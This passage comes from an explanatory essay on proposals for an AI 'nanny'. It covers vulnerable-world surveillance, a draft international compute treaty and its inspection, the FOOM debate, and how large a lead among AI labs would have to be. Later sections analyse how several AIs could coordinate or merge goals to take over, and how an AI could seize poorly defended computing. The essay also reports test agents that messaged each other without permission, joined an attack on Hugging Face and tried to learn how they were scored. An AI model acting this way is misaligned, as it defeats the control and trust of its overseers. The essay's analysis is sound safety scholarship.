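| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker unharmed |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
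| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that ordinary care misses | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

AI could fit more than one row. An AI that taught amateurs to make a deadly virus would create a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as a real case of Type 2a, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. If every developer cooperated but they all wrongly believed the machine was safe, the vulnerability would be Type 0.

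No single remedy works for all of these dangers. Close surveillance of citizens could stop a lone bomber, but it would do little to stop two states that each have a reason to strike first. Bostrom thinks it might make such conflicts worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

Bostrom considers some gentler remedies and finds them too weak. Giving up technology would mean ending nearly all invention, which he regards as itself an existential catastrophe. Postponing dangerous inventions while speeding up protective ones is worth trying, but it mostly just delays the danger. Making people less destructive helps surprisingly little against Type 1. If the number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to ten thousand, with each of the four factors of ten equally likely,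 halving the number of such people would save civilization in only about 8 percent of cases, because halving covers less than a third of one factor of ten. His own estimate is 5 or 10 percent.

Nick Bostrom's remaining safeguards are much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. For the policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Some dangers would also require an authority above the states, because if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else.

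Bostrom doubts that governments can safely wait until a black ball appears. A surveillance system takes years to build, and governments might have only a few days' or hours' warning. One option is to build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone could later use the system to impose totalitarian rule.

His argument therefore supports powerful government, but it supports a nanny only if people cannot provide that government themselves. He also leaves open whether the remedy would do more good than harm. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that the urn contains black balls but still rejects worldwide surveillance. Hanson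 (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### A thousand dangerous groups

Some simple arithmetic shows why Bostrom wants policing to be almost perfect. Suppose 1,000 groups each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. Each group has a 99.9 percent chance of causing none, so the yearly risk is

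1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If each group's chance is ten times smaller, at 0.01 percent, the yearly risk falls to about 10 percent, but the risk over ten years still reaches 63 percent. The risk depends almost entirely on the number of groups multiplied by the chance for each, so halving every group's chance doesn't lower it if the number of groups doubles. Goertzel's premises imply that both the number of groups and the chance for each are rising.

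The groups need not be malicious. Bostrom points out that when many people can each take a risky step alone, and they judge the evidence differently, someone will probably take it even if it is very unwise. He and his co-authors call this the "unilateralist's curse". A laboratory that wrongly believed its superintelligence was safe would be one of the thousand groups.

The yearly risk of 63 percent, however, depends on the assumption that the groups are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of weapon works, in which case each group has a 1 percent chance of using it each year, and a 90 percent chance that it does not work at all. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1 percent, but the yearly risk to the world falls to about 10 percent. A first year without an attack would also be strong evidence that the weapon does not work. Groups may also affect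 one another. A successful attack may inspire imitators, as Bostrom expects, and a failed one may alert the police to the other groups.

Real groups also tend to depend on the same supplies. A government can stop a thousand groups that all need a rare chip or a particular laboratory machine much more easily than a thousand that need only glass and a battery, because it can watch the supplier.

If the authorities stop nine attempts in ten, the yearly risk falls from 63 percent to 10 percent. Stopping 99 in 100 cuts it to 1 percent a year, which still adds up to 63 percent over a century. To keep the risk over the century to about 1 percent, they would have to stop 9,999 attempts in 10,000. Several imperfect defences can stop more attempts together than any of them alone. If police stop nine attempts in ten, and vaccines or air filters contain nine in ten of the rest, only one attempt in 100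 succeeds. This again assumes that the defences fail independently, but a plot that fools the police may also be more likely to defeat the vaccine.

In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argues that states will not come close to this standard. Some scholars had suggested that states should become slightly less liberal and watch their citizens more closely. Torres replies that the technologies that give small groups such destructive power also weaken the state's ability to enforce any law. Torres sees only one plausible escape, which is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract.

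Torres and Bostrom disagree about whether technology does more to help the police or the people they are trying to stop. Bostrom thinks state surveillance is growing quickly, at least in the physical world, and that full use of the technology available in 2019 could already have handled a considerable share of Type 1 dangers. If he is right, Torres underestimates what the police can do. Bostrom is far less hopeful about cooperation between states. Even if Torres is right, a superintelligence could not help until someone had built it and made it reliably friendly, so Torres concludes that researchers should give priority to the problem of controlling one. Until they succeed, human governments would have to keep dangerous technology in check.

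### A treaty against superintelligence

Governments would not need to watch everybody to prevent dangerous AI. Unlike Bostrom's imaginary bomb, frontier AI requires thousands of expensive chips that very few companies can make, and a treaty could take advantage of this.

Yudkowsky once hoped that a superintelligence would keep the peace, but he now wants to stop anyone from building one. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, then drafted a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and the researchers describe the numbers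 in it as best guesses.

The United States and China would lead the agreement. They would start as the only members of an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. Its head could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues think both countries are indispensable. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without enforcement in other countries might gain a couple of years.

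Member countries would first have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each would register every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips and move them into declared buildings that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This would be easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them.

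The treaty would then limit training, the process by which a model acquires its abilities. It would measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Reported in advance, approved in writing by American and Chinese inspectors on site, and limited to techniques on an approved list |
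| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limits also fit the rule about chips, because sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small unregistered cluster could not easily carry out a banned training run.

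Inspectors would next have to check what the registered chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs far more communication than running a finished model. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

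The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters regret but consider necessary. According to a study they cite, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After four years, a training run of 10²² operations, which nobody would supervise, could achieve almost as much as a run of 10²⁴ did at the start. The treaty would therefore forbid work on more efficient general-purpose training and on better AI chips, while allowing research on uses such as medical diagnosis. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to track a significant share of them.

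If one country suspected another of cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection. Once the council agreed, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Sanctions and visa bans would come next. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in a country that had never signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what it was doing and what would make it stop. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters or making them unusable.

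These measures would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. The drafters suggest lifting the ban once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree that their methods work. People would decide when those conditions were met. The ban resembles Goertzel's nanny in purpose and perhaps in duration, but humans would enforce it and could change it.

### Could anyone cheat?

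Cheating would be difficult on a large scale but easier on a small one. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, while a run a hundred times larger would take more than three years. A cheat could break the rules quickly but would struggle to reach the frontier unless someone secretly discovered a much more efficient method. A study the drafters cite estimates that one earlier advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of progress at once.

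Another weakness of the text is that the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because such inspections need the council's agreement and the two countries would be its first members. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and on the inspectors already in declared buildings. The council would also judge afterwards whether an attack had been justified, and a member that had launched one could presumably block the verdict.

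A bigger problem is that since August 2025 AI has begun to speed up AI research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic indicated. The draft lets people keep using existing models because at that time these did not seem able to do much towards building a superintelligence. A treaty signed now would therefore probably have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be much harder to verify, and might become impossible if governments waited too long.

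They accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a fair comparison if a superintelligence is coming soon and would obey its owners. Someone who expects neither will mainly see the drawbacks of the new powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This requires less trust than a treaty but just as much information, since states cannot sabotage a project they have not noticed. Rivals would also have to guess how close a project was to success, and without inspectors to correct it, a wrong guess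 could start a war.

### AI as the inspector's assistant

Inspection on this scale produces far more information than people can read. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already collects over a million pieces of encrypted data from about 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place. In a treaty on AI, software could compare a data centre's electricity use with the work its owner had declared and report anything odd. The software would do much of the monitoring that a nanny would do, but human inspectors would decide whether to visit, and governments would decide what to do about a violation.

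Bostrom describes "structured transparency", a way to stop the owner of such a system from misusing it. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Under the draft treaty's simpler safeguard, the technical body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, and each would check it separately. Each could use its own AI for this, so neither would have to trust a machine the other had built.

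Human control also depends on how much the machine reports. If an AI watched eight billion people and wrongly reported one in a million each day, a large staff could examine all 8,000 false alarms. If it wrongly reported one in ten thousand, there would be 800,000 a day, and tired officials might start approving whatever it recommended. Chip monitoring under a treaty is easier to keep under human control than a Panopticon because there are far fewer things to watch.

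The sociologist James Hughes proposed something similar for AI already loose on the internet. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk to a conference on the singularity, Hughes (2007) wanted governments and computer security firms to extend the networks that already dealt with computer viruses by building detectors and countermeasures for machine intelligence with a will of its own. His example was the Storm Worm, malicious software that had reportedly taken over as many as two million computers. When security researchers repeatedly tried to download it for study, the infected machines attacked them. Hughes thought a program could be a serious nuisance without being as clever as a person, as rats and cockroaches are.

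Hughes wanted democratic governments to control the most dangerous capacities, the AI equivalents of bombs. He pointed out that about 40 countries already restricted exports of some software and supercomputers under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996.

Hughes saw a difficulty in his own plan. The police would probably need AI too, and he compared them to a soldier who takes an elephant into battle and may not be able to control it. An AI weak enough for people to control might be too weak to catch dangerous ones. Hughes did not resolve this, but suggested that people might enhance their own intelligence to keep up. The difficulty is smaller if governments act before anyone builds a superintelligence, because inspectors can count chips without having to outwit one.

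### What governments have managed so far

Supporters of an AI treaty usually point to nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, and inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also learned to check on each other without much trust. The START treaty of 1991 set limits that required each to retire more than 4,000 warheads, and their inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

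This history also includes serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs, and North Korea left it and did the same. Iran carried out undeclared enrichment work, and the response eventually included sabotage and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes. Most of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb favoured international control of nuclear energy, but their governments did not adopt it, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. The nuclear powers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads. Bostrom regards nuclear weapons as the most obvious collective problem the world has faced, and the world has still not solved it.

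How encouraging the nuclear precedent is for AI depends on how many failures people could survive. Keeping the number of nuclear states to nine is a considerable achievement, since the world has lived with nine. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty would have failed as soon as anyone built one. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that their precedents show only that states can agree to such measures, not that the measures will work.

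Governments have sometimes acted before a weapon came into use, as they did when a protocol to a United Nations convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have proved much harder to regulate under the same convention. Governments decided in 2013 to begin discussing them, but 13 years later the talks have produced no binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a few unwilling states can block the others, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

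A similar delay would ruin a treaty based on computing power. If training methods kept improving threefold every year, 13 years would reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about 1.6 million. A single H100 could then achieve the same result as a run at the treaty's upper limit in roughly ten minutes. The trend may well slow before then, but the calculation shows why the draft gives countries 120 days to register their chips.

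The comparison may be too gloomy in one respect. Giving up autonomous weapons means losing a military advantage, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably destroy the state that built it too. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to sign a treaty and to insist that others did, but those who thought they could control a superintelligence would see it as the greatest military advantage and have a strong reason to delay signing.

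The American government has so far relied mainly on AI companies to prevent dangerous AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor test them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to watch over it. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

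Outside auditors could discover problems that a company would prefer to ignore, and the accord says turning the steps into law over time may make sense. But the steps are voluntary, and they concern how the companies supervise their work rather than how powerful an AI they may build. The companies are also rivals in the race they are supposed to police. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

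Less than a week earlier, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) had urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for "another warning shot". In late 2025, tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

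None of the companies that signed the White House accord is Chinese, so it does nothing to solve the problem Scher and colleagues consider decisive. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They therefore propose starting with modest steps, such as sharing information and building confidence, and adding the restrictions as political support grows. Arms control has usually developed this way, but the longer it takes, the more chips there will be to find and the less computing power a violator will need.

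## Would one AI or a coalition of AIs come to dominate anyway?

An AI could end up governing the world even if nobody built it for that purpose or voted for it. One system might improve so much faster than the rest that no one could stop it, or several systems might join forces. Whether this is likely is a separate question from whether it would be desirable.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely than not, partly because of a historical trend. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added multinational organizations and regional alliances. If the trend continues far enough, it ends with one agency.

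The trend toward larger political units is weaker evidence than it looks, because large units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires dissolved. Smaller groups have also often united out of fear of outsiders, and a world union would have no outsiders to fear. The trend concerns organizations of people, so it gives little reason to expect an AI to end up in charge.

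Bostrom also expects technology to help a single agency hold the world together. Better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, faster communication and AI could all make this easier. He thinks cryptography could make it harder, because encryption can hide people from a would-be ruler as they move more of their lives and business online. But this would hinder only a singleton that relied on strong central control, and encryption can fail. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer American standards.

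Bostrom's remaining reason is that someone could gain a decisive lead, one large enough to stop everyone else from catching up. He thinks a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could provide one. The leader would then hold others back, especially in the technologies its own security depended on. Of all his reasons, this one most directly suggests domination by an AI or the people who own it, and it could happen within years.

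The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever once formed, whereas a world without one can always form one later. Suppose the chance of a permanent singleton forming is 10 percent in each century. The chance that one exists is then about 65 percent after ten centuries (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 96 percent after thirty. Someone who expects many competing AIs for the next fifty years can still accept the hypothesis. The calculation fails if the chance per century shrinks over time, for example because people or machines have settled too far apart for anyone to control them all.

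### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a runaway AI

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for weeks on their shared blog about whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Both expected enormous change. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson extrapolated from earlier economic revolutions to a world economy that doubled every month. They disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen across the whole economy or inside a single project.

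Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses each one to produce the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong head start, the team did not come to dominate. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come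 from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens if winning once provides resources for winning again, if the first to arrive can seize something valuable and defend it easily, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors buy from each other, use the same standards, own shares in each other or can see what the others are doing. The most extreme winner in history is our own form of life, which seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

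Yudkowsky agreed with everything on the list but thought that Engelbart's project had lacked the most important ingredient, because its tools did not give the team better brains. He argued that throughout history, whatever did the improving had itself barely changed. The brains that natural selection designed did not change how it worked, and people later invented science using the same kind of brain as the first farmers. He considered an AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking to be new because it would improve the very thing that was doing the improving.

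Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows in a straight line, y = mt. An owner who reinvests it earns interest on the interest, so the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. He used the example to explain why he expected a break with past trends, though he did not think such a simple equation could describe a real AI.

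Feedback can also die out. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, speeds up once when run on its own code and then never improves again. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron releases on average slightly fewer than one more, and grows if each releases slightly more than one. He therefore expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively, which he called going "FOOM", because steady progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require an implausibly exact balance between the two.

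He argued from evolution that the process would not stall just short of human ability. Natural selection did not take longer and longer over each step towards the human brain, which is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. This suggests that better designs did not become drastically harder to find as brains approached ours. It is weaker evidence about the range above human ability, where an AI would have to keep finding better designs.

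In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years. Hanson replied in the comments that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Much of what has happened since fits Hanson's picture better. Yudkowsky expected intelligence to come mostly from deep insights into how a mind should work, and thought a small group of programmers could teach an AI much of what it needed. Today's best systems come from several large companies that use similar methods and vast numbers of chips.

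But the feedback that Yudkowsky described has now begun. METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and from this Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone sped it up about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they now expect that at some point in 2027 an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

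Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that an explosion would follow. He divides the loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The second step could fail because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without any acceleration in the supply of chips, and Davidson thinks this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. Chips could still become the limit later, and he concludes that it "could go either way". If chips do become the limit, a leading company will find it hard to get far ahead of a rival that owns just as many.

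A speed-up of 1.7 times puts the loop, so far, between stalling and exploding, in the middle range that Yudkowsky thought an AI would pass through very quickly, if at all. He could fairly reply that the loop has not closed yet, because people still do part of the work.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose that the capability of the best AI doubles every T months, and that a rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

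2^(L/T).

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a system with a three-month lead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals could (2^(3/3.6)). If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would let it complete tasks 8 times as long.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 3.6 months | Capability doubles every month |
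|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4,096 times |

Even if Hanson is right that improvements spread, they must therefore spread faster as AI improves faster to prevent a decisive lead. If capability doubled every week and rivals still needed three months to copy each advance, the leader would always be 13 doublings ahead, a factor of about 8,000. The rivals' own AIs would presumably help them copy advances more quickly, but might not help them build data centres any faster.

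The formula also holds only if everyone improves at the same rate. Suppose the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research, so that its capability doubles every 1.8 months while the rival's still doubles every 3.6. After a year, the rival would need 15 months to reach the leader's current level, up from three at the start, and the ratio of their capabilities would have risen from 1.8 to about 18. This is close to what Yudkowsky feared. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it is happening, because METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

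These ratios compare task lengths in hours of human work, which are a poor measure of power. An AI that can manage a two-day programming job is not twice as able to win a war or run a country as one that can manage a one-day job. The tasks also come from a narrow range of work. The research group Epoch AI found that the measured acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for most of a ruler's work.

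Even in programming, the tests may overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that the AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI had measured and 41 times what Google had. The chart's figures for how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would probably affect all companies' models in the same way, so it casts more doubt on what the models can do than on which of them is ahead.

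Power also depends on how many copies of an AI its owner can run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI systems' total research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold and their efficiency about tenfold. Human research effort grows by around 4 percent a year. At those rates, a company three months ahead in both chips and efficiency could run about 2.2 times as many AI researchers as its rival. A less efficient rival could cancel that advantage by owning 2.2 times as many chips.

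A small lead could still be decisive if the first AI to reach some threshold could shut the others out. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defends it against other AIs. Its success would depend on how well everyone else had protected their computers, and being 1.8 times better might or might not be enough.

### The gaps in late 2026

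In November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were almost equally capable. On 11 November, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point difference represented roughly four months of progress. By 17 November OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

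OpenAI had been developing its model all along, so it did not make four months of progress in eight days. Release dates are an unreliable guide to who is ahead inside the laboratories, but they do show that Anthropic had very little time to exploit the public lead its record score gave it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

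The releases that Raschka lists show no clear sign that the gap is widening. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured a lag of 4.4 months on METR's data and calculated from it that closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long. The formula above gives the same ratio if task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla found that it was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but closed models may already have sped up, since METR later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for the leading public models.

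The gap is larger in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. If an AI tried to dominate by breaking into its rivals' computers, this gap would matter more than the average gap across all abilities.

These comparisons all use publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold. These two companies' lead over everyone else may therefore be much larger than it appears from the published figures. The report gives less reason to think that either is far ahead of the other, because both have such models.

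A company that used its best AI only for its own research could build up a lead that no outsider saw. Anthropic already guards its methods closely. When it removed evidence from METR's assessment, it described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently agrees with Hanson that leaks help competitors, but it may not be able to prevent them. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps a copy of the model.

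On this evidence, no single AI is likely to dominate if progress continues at its current pace. One might if research sped up sharply at one company and its methods stayed secret, or if a government or a company's leaders used AI to seize power. The first possibility looks less remote than it did a year ago, because AI is now speeding up the research, but the known gaps are still too small to give anyone a decisive lead.

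### How several AIs could take over together

Small gaps between AIs do not guarantee that people will stay in charge, because the AIs might cooperate with one another. Hanson's argument concerns how far one competitor can get ahead of the others.

The simplest coalition would consist of copies of one model. A company may run many thousands of copies at once, and their goals are probably similar because they have had the same training. If those goals favoured some outcome in the world that people opposed, the copies could work towards it together without negotiating. However, copies may also work against each other, for example if each copy's goal is to get the highest score for itself, or if their users give them opposing instructions.

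AIs with different goals could bargain. Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and a fight would destroy 20 units. The stronger AI has a 70 percent chance of winning the remaining 80. On average, a fight would give the stronger AI 56 units and the weaker one 24. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger AI more than 56 units and less than 76 is better for both.

The difficulty is keeping the agreement. If the stronger AI is also improving faster, it may demand new terms next year, so the weaker one might prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Yudkowsky added "compacts" to Hanson's list because competitors that can make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds will end up less unequal. Hanson had already pointed out that firms with large stakes in each other may care less which of them wins.

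Two AIs might make their agreement binding by merging their goals. They would build a joint successor, hand over their resources to it, and give it the goal of maximizing

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ measure how good an outcome is by the standards of each AI, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects their bargaining power. Once the successor was in control, neither of the original AIs could back out. Before agreeing, each would want proof that the successor really had this goal. Nobody can yet provide such proof for a large neural network, and each AI would have a reason to cheat the other while they were building it.

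Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code could spread among AIs from rival companies without a joint successor and without any of the companies intending it. The code might leave people out if they had too little to offer or could not understand what the AIs were agreeing to. AIs could also keep one another in check instead of combining. Which happens depends partly on how easily they can communicate and verify each other's promises.

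In July 2026, AI agents coordinated without permission while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages, and hundreds of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

These agents were far from governing anything. They all worked for one company, on one test, so they had fewer obstacles to cooperating than AIs from rival companies would. They apparently wanted information about their scores, not authority over people. A coalition of AIs that wanted to rule would have to stay together for years, secure its own chips and electricity, and prevent people from switching it off. It would also need many people to obey it, or enough robots to do without them.

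## Could an AI police the world and still keep to its limits?

Unlike a coalition of AIs that seized power and ruled against people's wishes, a nanny would get its power from people, who would attach conditions that would have to bind it. The nanny must be strong enough to find and stop every rival AI on Earth, but people must still be able to restrain it, unless it is so reliably obedient that they don't need to.

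Let C be the nanny's ability, R the ability of the strongest rival that someone might build, and H the highest ability that people can still control from outside, with monitors, locks and an off switch. A nanny that depends on outside control has to satisfy

R < C ≤ H.

Outside control can keep the nanny to its limits only while R is below H, so that an AI people can still control is able to catch the most dangerous one. This comparison is rough, because a single number is a crude measure of ability and a nanny with a government's resources might catch a rival somewhat cleverer than itself. But if R rises past H, outside control is no longer enough, and the nanny's own goals have to keep it within its mandate. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for controlling AGI from outside and found that most writers on the subject thought such measures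 might gain time with weaker systems but would be useless against a true superintelligence.

### Is a nanny as hard to build as a Friendly AI?

In a 2012 paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that the nanny may be "FAI-complete", meaning that building it would require nearly everything that building a Friendly AI (FAI) requires. The phrase imitates a computer science term for problems where an efficient solution to one would solve a whole class. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute at the time, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the suggestion is right, Goertzel's premise that a nanny is significantly easier to create than a Friendly AI is false. Muehlhauser and Salamon would still have welcomed the extra time that a nanny might provide. They gave two examples of problems that the projects share.

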